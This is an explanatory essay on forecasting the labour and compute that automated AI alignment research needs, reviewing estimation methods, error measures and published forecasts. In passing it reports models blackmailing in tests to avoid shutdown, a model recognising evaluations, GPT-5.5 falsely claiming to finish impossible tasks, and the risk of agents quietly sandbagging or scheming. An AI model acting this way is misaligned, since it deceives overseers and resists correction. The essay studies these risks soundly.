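# Forecasting the research effort needed for automated alignment work

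## What effort forecasting and automated alignment research are

Effort forecasting is the prediction of how much labour a piece of work will take. Architects, film producers and software firms do this routinely because they have to agree a price or hire people before the work begins. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, raises the same problem. The planner of an alignment program (an organised body of such research with a stated goal) has to estimate how many researcher-years, how many agent-hours and how much compute the goal will take, and judge how reliable those estimates are. A researcher-year is one researcher working full time for one year. An agent-hour is one AI agent (a language model equipped to carry out long tasks on its own) running for one hour, regardless of what it achieves. Compute is the processing that computer chips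 perform to run the agents and their experiments.

Effort is the amount of labour a task takes, and people easily confuse it with elapsed time and cost. Suppose two researchers work full time for six months on a test for deceptive behaviour in a model, and on the last day they set fifty agents to run the test for 24 hours. The effort is one researcher-year plus 1,200 agent-hours, the elapsed time is six months, and the cost is two half-year salaries plus the computing bill. Two extra researchers would probably shorten the elapsed time but raise the effort, since people who work together spend time on coordination. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, describe a Lego experiment in which teams of two needed 36 minutes of labour on average to build a model, counting everyone's time, and teams of four needed 53. The larger teams used almost 50% more labour but, if everyone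 worked throughout, finished in about 13 minutes instead of 18.

### Alignment research and its automation

Developers train a modern AI system on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the resulting model can behave in ways they did not want. It may flatter its users, or pass a programming test by tampering with the test. Alignment researchers study why this happens, build tests that detect it, and develop training methods and safeguards against it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides the field by how people check its results. Empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run an experiment and others ask whether the hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts next. Conceptual alignment research can't be checked this way, so reviewers have to think a claim through, much as philosophers do.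 Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement by this method much weaker than its record with experiments. Both kinds are harder to judge than work assessed only by whether a score went up, which is common in research on making AI more capable.

In automated alignment research, AI agents propose, run and analyse studies, while humans set the goals and check the results. The main argument for it is speed. Carlsmith argues that if AI labour accelerates the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on a small number of humans, the humans will probably run out of time. On this view, the milestone to aim for is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term Carlsmith adapts from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith distinguishes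 this milestone from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in making sure that the research is safe and good. A budget for automated research may therefore still need to include human supervision even after the milestone is reached.

Carlsmith also treats a shortage of time, compute or staff as a serious way for automated alignment research to fail, even after capable and safe AI researchers exist, and offers no remedy except doing the work. The amount of work is therefore worth forecasting. Carlsmith also worries that an AI system with goals of its own might deliberately hold back good research. This matters for measuring effort in agent-hours, because an hour of that system's running time would still count as one agent-hour. Agents have already done some alignment research, though the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized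 Alignment Failures* (2026) cover ten failures that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and the paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research.

### Three families of method

Most knowledge about forecasting effort on intellectual work of this size comes from software development. Clients wanted estimates for investment decisions and managers wanted them for planning, and researchers have worked on the problem since at least the 1960s. Most of these researchers tried to build formal models, according to Jørgensen's *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (2007). The early models used regression, which fits a line or curve to data on finished projects. Later researchers tried neural networks, genetic programming and automated searches for similar cases. A review published in 2007 counted 184 journal papers that introduced and evaluated such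 models, but software engineers mostly kept using their own judgment.

Effort forecasting methods fall into three families, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give an example of each. One family, estimation by analogy, predicts effort from the recorded effort of similar finished projects. In their example, a hiker who needed five hours for a mountain last year expects to need about five for another of similar height and distance.

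A parametric model is a formula that an analyst fits to past projects and uses to predict effort from a size measure and other measured characteristics. A size measure is a count of how much people have to produce, such as lines of code or features. For example, a teacher who has recorded spending 10 minutes on preparation, 5 minutes on each multiple-choice test and 15 on each essay can predict that five tests and seven essays will take 10 + 5 × 5 + 15 × 7 = 140 minutes.

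Bottom-up estimation splits the work into tasks, estimates each one and adds up the estimates. For example, if the four parts of a software project are estimated at 100, 400, 50 and 50 hours, and administration adds 20%, the total is 720 hours.

Expert judgment is not on this list because it can supply the numbers in all three. Jørgensen separates judgment from models by the quantification step, the final step, which turns an understanding of the work into a number. An estimate is judgment-based if that step relies on intuition and model-based if it uses a fixed rule or calculation. For example, a planner who remembers two earlier projects and feels that the new one is "about four researcher-years" is using analogy with judgment, while one who takes the median effort of the three closest projects in a database is using analogy with a model. In a bottom-up estimate, the list of tasks may be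 explicit and open to review while the hours for each task are still intuition. Jørgensen finds signs of this in transcripts of estimation meetings, where people seldom give an analytical argument for a figure and often begin with "I think that" or "I feel that".

Judgment also enters models through their inputs. Many parametric models have the form

effort = *a* × size^*b* × adjustment factor

where *a* and *b* are constants from past data and the adjustment factor reflects such things as the complexity of the project and the skills of its staff. The calculation is mechanical, but nobody knows the size of a program exactly before it exists, and its complexity is somebody's opinion. Jørgensen points out that the output can therefore inherit the optimism of the person who typed in the inputs. An alignment planner who enters "40 experiments" into a formula has the same difficulty, because the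 number of experiments still to come is itself a forecast.

### What an estimate refers to

People can't judge whether an estimate was wrong unless they know what it was an estimate of. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a survey in which software developers estimated the same programming task under the same instructions, then explained what they had meant by their number. Of the developers, 37% meant the effort needed under ideal conditions, with no unexpected problems. The most likely effort was what 27% meant, while 9% meant a cautious figure that would very likely suffice and 5% meant the median, which the work is as likely to exceed as not. The remaining 22% did not know what they had meant, although they all produced estimates regularly.

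These quantities differ because effort has a lopsided distribution. A task estimated at two hours can overrun by six hours but can't finish six hours early. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with a commute over 1,000 mornings. The most likely driving time is 30 minutes, the median is about 37 and the mean is about 40, but a driver who wants to be 90% sure of arriving on time must allow 55. They recommend that forecasters attach probabilities to their figures. Forecasters can give a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the actual figure with a stated probability, or a single figure with a stated chance of being enough. The 90% prediction interval for the commute is 23 to 60 minutes. Some organisations plan with an amount that has a 50% chance of being enough and budget for one that has an 85% chance.

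### Measuring the error

Two measures of error recur in this literature, and they give different values for the same forecast. If a task estimated at 100 hours takes 140, the overrun is 40% and the absolute percentage error is 29%. The overrun is the actual effort minus the estimate, divided by the estimate (40/100). The absolute percentage error is the absolute difference between the two, divided by the actual effort (40/140). Its average over many projects is the mean absolute percentage error, which software researchers usually call the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE).

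When percentage error is calculated by dividing by the actual effort, an underestimate's error cannot exceed 100%, because an estimate cannot fall below zero, while an overestimate's error has no limit. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) noted this for economic forecasts in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, and Shepperd and MacDonell (2012) show it with two imaginary projects in *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation*. Those projects are the last two rows below. The last column gives the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the actual effort.

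| Estimate (hours) | Actual (hours) | Overrun | Absolute percentage error | Log of estimate/actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 40% | 29% | −0.34 |
| 196 | 140 | −29% | 40% | +0.34 |
| 10 | 100 | 900% | 90% | −2.30 |
| 100 | 10 | −90% | 900% | +2.30 |

The estimates in the last two rows are both off by 90 hours, but the percentage error is ten times as large for the overestimate. Someone who answered "zero hours" to every question would have an error of exactly 100%, and would beat a forecaster whose estimates were always two and a half times the actual hours.

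The wider the uncertainty, the more the measure favors a low guess. If an alignment problem will take either 10 or 1,000 researcher-years, with equal probability, a forecast of 10 has an expected error of 49.5%, since it is either exactly right or 99% too low. A forecast of 100, which is wrong by a factor of ten either way, has an expected error of 495%, and for a forecast of 1,000 the figure is 4,950%. A planner who wanted the best expected score would therefore forecast 10, with a 50% chance of underestimating the work by 990 researcher-years.

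The bias also affects which methods look best. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, explains why choosing between methods by mean absolute percentage error systematically favours those that predict too low. A similar pattern appears in real data. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001), in *What accuracy statistics really measure*, compared the predictions of three formulas fitted to 81 software projects. The measure ranked first the only formula whose median estimate fell below the actual effort, by about 10%. A rival measure, the share of estimates within 25% of the actual effort, ranked the same formula last. Kitchenham and colleagues add that underestimates usually do more harm than overestimates, so the measure penalises the more harmful error less. *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002) reports that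 the measure failed to select the best model in its simulations, and calls the conclusions of the previous 15 to 25 years of research on prediction models unreliable.

That verdict may be too sweeping. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, asked which kind of estimate gets the lowest expected error under this measure. They assumed that effort is roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The most likely effort is then e^(μ−σ²), the median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ+σ²/2). Dividing by the actual effort gives extra weight to tasks that turned out small, which lowers the best-scoring estimate from the median to the most likely value. The measure is therefore fair to forecasters who were asked for the most likely effort, but not to those who gave a median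 or a mean. With a median of 100 hours and σ = 0.5, for example, the most likely effort is 78 hours and the mean is 113. The best-scoring estimate is then 78 hours, though about 69% of such tasks will take longer.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the mean percentage error. Armstrong and Collopy recommend the median percentage error when there are many forecasts to compare, because it reduces the bias towards low forecasts. Tofallis prefers the logarithm in the last column of the table, which treats an estimate 1.4 times too high and one 1.4 times too low as equally bad. Shepperd and MacDonell average the gaps in hours between forecast and actual effort, then compare the result with random guessing, in which the forecast for each project is the actual effort of another project chosen at random. Their standardised accuracy is the percentage by which a method's average gap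 is smaller than the average gap from guessing, so a score of zero means that the method did no better than guessing.

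## What counts as finished, and the forecasts of alignment effort so far

All these error measures need the actual effort, which nobody can record until the work is finished. A software project usually ends when the client accepts the program, but alignment research has no client, and researchers disagree about what they would have to deliver. One planner may want a model that no longer flatters its users, while another wants a method that works on every AI system anyone ever builds. Their estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand even if they agree about how fast researchers work.

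### Possible finish lines

"Finished" is easiest to define for failures that can be measured. Public benchmarks exist for deception, flattery, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and several other failures, so a planner can declare the work done when a model's score passes a set level. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports progress as the share of "safety headroom" closed, where headroom is the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one. A model that starts at 60 out of 100 and ends at 90 has closed 75% of its headroom. Problems like this are outcome-gradable, meaning a computer can score the result against a fixed measure.

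Developers have already met some targets of this sort. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that earlier Anthropic models would resort to blackmail in tests to prevent their own shutdown. The company added some training data aimed at such behaviour, and the blackmail rate has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can also score well because it recognises the test, and Leike's team looked for this. They found and removed a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 better at spotting evaluations. The final model was less aware of being tested and also better behaved, so Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains little of the improvement. Still, nobody knows what fraction of alignment such benchmarks cover. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes common failures as quantifiable but calls measuring the success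 of alignment research "enormously challenging".

The other extreme is a general solution, a method that would keep AI systems of any capability behaving as intended. Some policy proposals depend on one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes that demand and argues that the problem can't be solved. People's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, so the target for alignment keeps changing. Even for a fixed target, computer scientists have proved that no procedure can decide for every sufficiently general system whether it will always meet the target. The paper also argues that systems that are each aligned can still do harm together.

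If Großmann is right, alignment is more like maintenance than construction, and a planner should forecast researcher-years per year instead of a total. But the mathematical part of the argument doesn't settle this, because, as Großmann acknowledges, the proofs concern the worst case, and developers can meet narrow objectives under restricted conditions. Regulators approve aircraft without a proof that covers every possible flight. Alignment could also count as finished once the risk is tolerable, although that may be a long way off. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the risk levels that people accept from nuclear reactors.

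Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes "winning" from "not losing" in *Three types of automated alignment work*. Winning would mean automating conceptual alignment research well. The work would then be approximately done, because the automated researchers could prepare and check everything else. Not losing means keeping each generation of AI safe enough to avoid catastrophe in the meantime. A planner can budget one generation at a time for not losing, but winning is harder to budget for because conceptual research gives no verifiable signal of progress.

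### A program that assesses one model at a time

A safety assessment of the next model is an intermediate goal, between a benchmark score and a general solution. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated alignment program centered on such an assessment, which estimates whether the next AI agent is "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about unnoticed errors, which could make the assessment badly wrong even if no agent is scheming to sabotage the research.

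In each round of the program, many copies of the current agent, Agent N, work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. They produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. The estimate must show low risk and be calibrated, which means that if assessors gave many models a 99% chance of being safe, about 99% of them would be. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. If an agent will do this kind of research, the assessors must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge its work well enough to assess the next agent. The program works only if the first agent is not scheming, and it relies on each increase in capability being small.

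A forecaster can estimate the effort for one round, because the round ends with a definite product. The effort for the whole program is much harder to predict, because nobody knows how many rounds there will be and later rounds may need more work. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable agents to misbehave in more ways, each of which needs tests.

The human share of the work also changes. In the early rounds, humans choose the research directions and write the safety assessment, while agents generate test environments, run experiments and monitor other models. Later, agents invent new research approaches and metrics, and increasingly write the assessments too. Humans then act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

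Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks by how clearly people can tell success from failure. A "crisp" task has clear criteria, like proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A task is "fuzzy" if its criteria are unclear and experts may reasonably disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define a bus precisely. The dangerous ones are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", for which human judgment is systematically flawed.

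Every safety assessment contains tasks of this dangerous kind. Researchers can't test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, or experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much those results reveal about the real model, combine many uncertain findings into one probability, and decide which research directions deserve more resources. Even tasks that look well defined involve judgment. An agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour, for example, has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

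Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. Some errors will be unlike any a person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one agent share the same training, so they also share many blind spots, and they may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

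Leike is more hopeful. He expects that alignment researchers will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because it is in their own field, and that they can ask models to replicate the most interesting results many times. The disagreement is largely about whether these checks are independent. Replication by the same model will catch a coding mistake or a lucky result, but it will probably repeat an error that comes from the model's training.

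### How hard-to-check work distorts a count of progress

Planners often track a project by counting finished pieces of work. When research is hard to check, this count depends on how strict the checking is. Suppose a program needs 100 sound results and its agents submit 100, of which 20 contain a serious error. If the reviewers catch ten of the errors, they accept 90 results and the program looks 90% finished, though only 80 results are sound. If the agents work faster and the reviewers have to hurry and catch only five, they accept 95 results, and the program looks closer to completion because the checking got worse. Bowkis and colleagues warn of this pressure on reviewers, since agents can produce far more research than people can carefully read.

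Agents' own reports are a poor basis for counting finished work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. A planner can catch these false reports by running the code, but has no similar check on a claim that an experiment shows how a future model will behave.

This distortion also affects later forecasts, because the effort recorded as actual includes the hours spent up to acceptance but not the hours people would have needed to find and repair the missed errors. Anyone who fits a model's constants to those records will underestimate the effort the next program needs.

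Correct results can also mislead a planner who counts them as independent when they are not. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that a model is scheming, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the papers provide no evidence if it is wrong. The probability is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is about fifty times as high even though the planner has counted ten finished papers in both cases.

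Bowkis and colleagues suggest an approach that might give planners a better measure. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture what researchers had learned. A separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and it would be scored on its accuracy. This score would not reward volume alone, but it would still carry over any error that runs through the original research.

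### Forecasts that people have made

People often forecast when AI will reach some level of capability but rarely forecast when alignment will be finished. In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew on a whiteboard when they expected artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities across most tasks, or AGI). They then tried to draw a "safety timeline", a forecast of when someone would solve alignment. Very few had ever analysed the question, and only a few offered a date. The latest date was 2037.

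The organisers turned this into a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, which they described as an illustration. They compared dates drawn at random from the curve with dates from a public forecast of AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and got a 59% chance that the alignment solution would come first. The curve used the latest date as its median, and it implied about a 7% chance that someone had solved alignment before the meeting.

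The organisers suggested that a panel of 15 recognised experts in AI safety judge whether a proposed solution counts as finished. Each expert would estimate the probability that the solution, if released within five years and without malicious interference, would lead advanced AI to increase human flourishing. The solution would pass if the average estimate exceeded a threshold such as 75%, 85% or 95%. The organisers still regarded the definition as an open question, and the forecast did not specify how many researchers would be working in the meantime.

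A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a much earlier date. It announced a team that would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, in four years. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to this work over the four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike, who co-led the team, said this was probably more than humanity had used for alignment research up to then. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the team had solved it.

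In an interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike explained that the team chose four years because it wanted a goal that was ambitious, felt achievable and would still be useful if AI advanced quickly, not because it had estimated the work. Working backwards from the mid-2027 deadline, Leike said the team should know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering, and should have nearly finished building it by mid-2026. The team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not smart enough to be very useful, and Leike expected the project to take longer if capable models came late. If the team missed the goal for other reasons, it would have to tell the public.

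OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after it started, when it had about 25 members and both leaders had left. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to the promised compute and that managers routinely refused its requests for more (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. One source said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute at the end. With 25 members throughout, the team would have put in about 22 researcher-years before it was disbanded, compared with 100 over the planned four years.

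In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that years are the right unit for such forecasts. They write that humanity probably wouldn't have much trouble with artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Without retries, they think even three hundred years of research would very likely end in agreement on a wrong answer. They compare this to astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. With ASI, they argue, the failure that revealed the mistake would also kill everyone. On this view, more researcher-years would make researchers more confident in their answer but not necessarily make it more accurate.

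The argument depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems. Transformer quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who recently quit an AI safety job, believing that current methods will be enough. Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because AI improves smoothly and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the failures of weak models don't show what will happen when AI becomes radically smarter, and no experiment on today's models can fully settle that question.

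Researchers at AI companies have recently sounded more optimistic, but their statements contain few numbers that a planner could use. Leike wrote in January 2026 that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Instead of aligning superintelligence directly, Leike proposed the easier goal of building a model, much like the alignment MVP, that researchers would trust more than themselves to do the work. Leike also called present work alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what models produce, and reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite much of a year's research. Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models are mostly well aligned, but argues that the hard parts have barely begun. Hubinger warns that an automated researcher "could take a while" to solve them, and that companies racing each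 other might not have the time. Neither Leike nor Hubinger gives a date or an amount of labour. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, comes a little closer. Greenblatt thinks international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, but doesn't specify how many people or how much compute that would take.

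No public forecast from 2025 or 2026 seems to state the total work of alignment in researcher-years. The closest equivalent measured in compute is an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). It describes a company that uses 50% of its compute to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. At full speed, the model's AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% probability that humans lose control. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the danger at any moment is proportional to e^(−*S*). With 5% of compute, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, so eight months of research cut the later danger in half. Half of this growth would happen with no dedicated compute. The other half increases with the square root of the compute share, so four times the compute makes knowledge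 grow only 1.5 times as fast.

In the model, taking extra safety compute from customers and spending it early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The model calculates risk from effort, so a planner who wanted to forecast effort would have to set an acceptable risk and solve for the compute. The answer would be only as reliable as the value 0.086, which Gan chose so that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both of those probabilities come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI scenarios. Gan states that the results show what those judgments imply and are not estimates.

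The AI Futures Project has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction, so the ten-year delay is not a forecast of how long alignment will take.

### Which of the forecasts could be scored

Scoring an effort forecast requires a stated amount of effort, a definition of finished that outsiders can check, and a record of the labour and compute actually used. None of these forecasts has all three.

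| Forecast | Amount stated | Finish line | What could be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| London meeting, 2022 | A date around 2037 | Average verdict of 15 experts (a suggestion) | The date, if someone convened the panel |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Four years and 20% of compute | Convincing the research community | The date, but not the compute |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | More than 300 years without retries | A correct theory of alignment | Nothing in practice |
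| Leike, 2026 | None | A trusted automated researcher | Nothing without a date |
| Gan, 2026 | Shares of compute | None, only a lower risk | Nothing, since the inputs are assumptions |

OpenAI's goal comes closest to being testable. In July 2027, someone could survey machine learning and safety researchers on whether they are convinced that the core problems are solved. But missing the goal would be weak evidence about how much work alignment takes, because the team stopped after less than a quarter of the planned time and, according to its members, didn't get the planned compute. OpenAI also never defined the amount of compute, so nobody could calculate an overrun. Even knowing the date of a solution would barely test the London curve, which is so wide that any year up to 2057 would fall within two standard deviations of its centre.

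Smaller forecasts would be easier to score. A planner could predict how many agent-hours it will take to close half the headroom on a deception benchmark, and check the prediction within weeks. A planner could also predict that 30 researcher-years and 200,000 agent-hours will produce a safety assessment of the next model, and that named outside reviewers will accept it. The reviewers might accept a flawed assessment, so an accurate forecast would show only that the planner can predict how much labour it takes to get an assessment accepted.

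## Estimating by analogy with past projects

A planner can predict the effort for a safety assessment by looking up how much similar assessments took. People do this informally when they remember an earlier project. In 1997, Martin Shepperd and Chris Schofield turned the practice into an algorithm that selects similar past projects and calculates the estimate. *Estimating software project effort using analogies* (Shepperd, 2025) looks back on that study and the 28 years of research since.

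### The algorithm

The planner first describes each finished project by a few features and records the effort it took. Shepperd and Schofield used only features known when a project starts, which ruled out lines of code. An alignment planner could use the number of experiments in the original plan, but not the number the team eventually ran.

Suppose a team has finished three projects that tested AI models for deceptive behaviour and is about to start a fourth. The numbers in this example are invented.

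| Project | Planned test scenarios | AI models to test | Effort (researcher-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 920 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 2,000 |
| C | 100 | 10 | 6,000 |
| New | 50 | 4 | ? |

The two features have different ranges, so the algorithm rescales each one to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the smallest past value and dividing by the range. A becomes the point (0, 0), B becomes (0.25, 0.25) and C becomes (1, 1). The new project is at (0.375, 0.25). Its straight-line distance from each precedent is the square root of the summed squared differences, which is √(0.375² + 0.25²), or 0.45, for A, 0.13 for B and 0.98 for C.

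The algorithm then picks the nearest few projects, usually two to five. Here the nearest two are A and B, which took 1,460 hours on average. That is probably too low, because the new project has 50 scenarios, while A had 20 and B had 40. If effort grows in proportion to the number of scenarios, A's 920 hours become 920 × 50/20 = 2,300, and B's 2,000 become 2,000 × 50/40 = 2,500. The adjusted estimate is their average, 2,400 researcher-hours. Researchers have tried more sophisticated adjustments, but Shepperd cites a comparison in which simple linear ones tended to do better.

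The rescaling is sensitive to unusual projects. If the team's records also included a project with 1,020 scenarios, the range would grow from 80 to 1,000, and the gap between A and C on this feature would shrink from 1 to 0.08. Similarity would then depend almost entirely on the number of models. The choice of features also matters. Shepperd reports that using every available feature with equal weight generally gives worse estimates than using a well-chosen subset, though finding that subset can take a lot of computation.

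People may be better than software at choosing which past projects to use as precedents. Walkerden and Jeffery (1999), in *An Empirical Study of Analogy-based Software Effort Estimation*, compared several ways of estimating by analogy and found this to be true for their data set. A team could therefore let its researchers choose the precedents and use a fixed rule to calculate the estimate.

### How it compares with regression

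Shepperd and Schofield tested the algorithm on nine data sets containing 275 software projects. They predicted each project's effort from the others and compared the results with stepwise regression, which builds a formula by adding or dropping one feature at a time. Analogy was at least as accurate as regression on all nine data sets. To see how many precedents the method needs, they also grew two of the data sets one project at a time. Accuracy began to level off at around ten projects, so an estimate from three, as in the example above, would be risky.

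Other researchers got different results. Briand, Langley and Wieczorek (2000) compared methods on European Space Agency data that included military and space projects, and found that ordinary regression beat analogy. Mair and Shepperd (2005), in *The consistency of empirical comparisons of regression and analogy-based software project cost prediction*, searched for every study that had used both methods and found 20. Nine favoured analogy, seven favoured regression and four found no clear difference. A later review by Idri and colleagues favoured analogy 36 to 4, but it counted each data set separately, so a paper that tested nine data sets could count nine times. Neither tally shows how much more accurate the better method was.

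Shepperd acknowledges weaknesses in the 1997 study. Both researchers wanted analogy to do better, and Shepperd thinks this may have unconsciously influenced their analysis and reporting. They reported their best results and left out how much accuracy varied. They also judged accuracy partly by the mean absolute percentage error, which they knew was lopsided. Shepperd now prefers alternatives such as standardised accuracy, which Shepperd and MacDonell proposed. Nobody can repeat the study exactly, because some of the data have disappeared and the original program no longer runs. Analogy is competitive with regression on this evidence, but a planner has no good reason to expect it to be more accurate on a new data set.

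### What a precedent includes

Analogy has an advantage that doesn't depend on these contests, which is that the recorded effort of a finished project includes the work nobody foresaw. If project B lost 300 hours because a model kept recognising the tests, those hours are part of its 2,000. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that someone who estimates from a task list has to identify such work in advance or add an allowance for it, whereas a close precedent often includes a realistic amount.

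The past project must closely resemble the new one, and people are bad at judging resemblance when they don't understand the new work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that the less planners know about a task, the more it looks like the first analogy that comes to mind. Early analogies for alignment, such as nuclear safety and computer security, are familiar, but that isn't evidence that alignment work will take similar effort.

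A close precedent can also mislead if it was unusual. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a large government organisation that completed a software project with exceptionally skilled people and well above normal productivity. It then used the time that project took as its estimate for a reasonably similar new one. The new project went more like a normal project, overran badly in time and cost, and had to drop part of its scope. An alignment team that estimates from its best-known success could easily make the same mistake, because the projects people remember and write up are often the ones that went well.

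Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's remedy is to move the estimate towards the average of a wider set of projects. In their hiking example, the estimate is five hours based on the closest precedent and three based on the hiker's usual speed. Weighting the two equally gives four. Suppose the team in the example above finds records of a dozen less similar projects, which took an average of 72 researcher-hours per scenario. For 50 scenarios, that gives 3,600 hours, and averaging this with the 2,400 from A and B gives 3,000. The closest precedents deserve more weight if similar tasks have usually taken similar amounts of time, and the wider average deserves more if those times have varied a lot.

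### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting relies almost entirely on the wider set of past projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later developed it into a procedure for transport projects. The planner chooses a reference class, a set of finished projects comparable to the new one, and looks at how all of them turned out. A common version keeps the planner's own estimate but adjusts it for the overruns in the class.

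Suppose ten comparable projects had overruns of −10%, 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 60%, 90%, 150% and 300%. The median is 40%, so a planner who has estimated 10 researcher-years should allow 14 for an even chance of having enough. Eight of the ten projects had overruns of 90% or less, so the planner should allow 19 for an 80% chance.

Some experimental evidence suggests that using past outcomes reduces optimism. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who collected and used the times they had spent on similar assignments gave less overoptimistic dates. The experiment is weak evidence about research programs because the students were predicting elapsed time rather than effort, and for familiar coursework.

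The method applies the same correction to every project, so it can remove the average bias of the class but doesn't separate easy projects from hard ones. If ten projects with the overruns above had each begun with an estimate of 10 researcher-years, the corrected forecast for each would be 14, though one would have taken 9 and another 40.

### Which class does alignment belong to?

Funded research grants are one possible comparison. Agencies such as the US National Science Foundation keep records of what they funded, and a planner could select grants about as mathematical or applied as alignment research. A single grant is closer in scale to one question within alignment than to the whole field. The work might be similar in size to working out the details of debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges.

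A grant's budget fixes the amount of effort in advance, so two researchers on a three-year grant put in six researcher-years whether or not they answer their question. To estimate the effort per answer, a planner would also need to know how often such grants succeed. If one in five answered its question, each answer would take about 30 researcher-years on average, assuming that failed attempts teach nothing and that every new attempt has the same chance of success. To find the success rate, someone would have to read the old proposals and judge which questions the researchers actually answered, and the published papers may make the rate look higher than it was.

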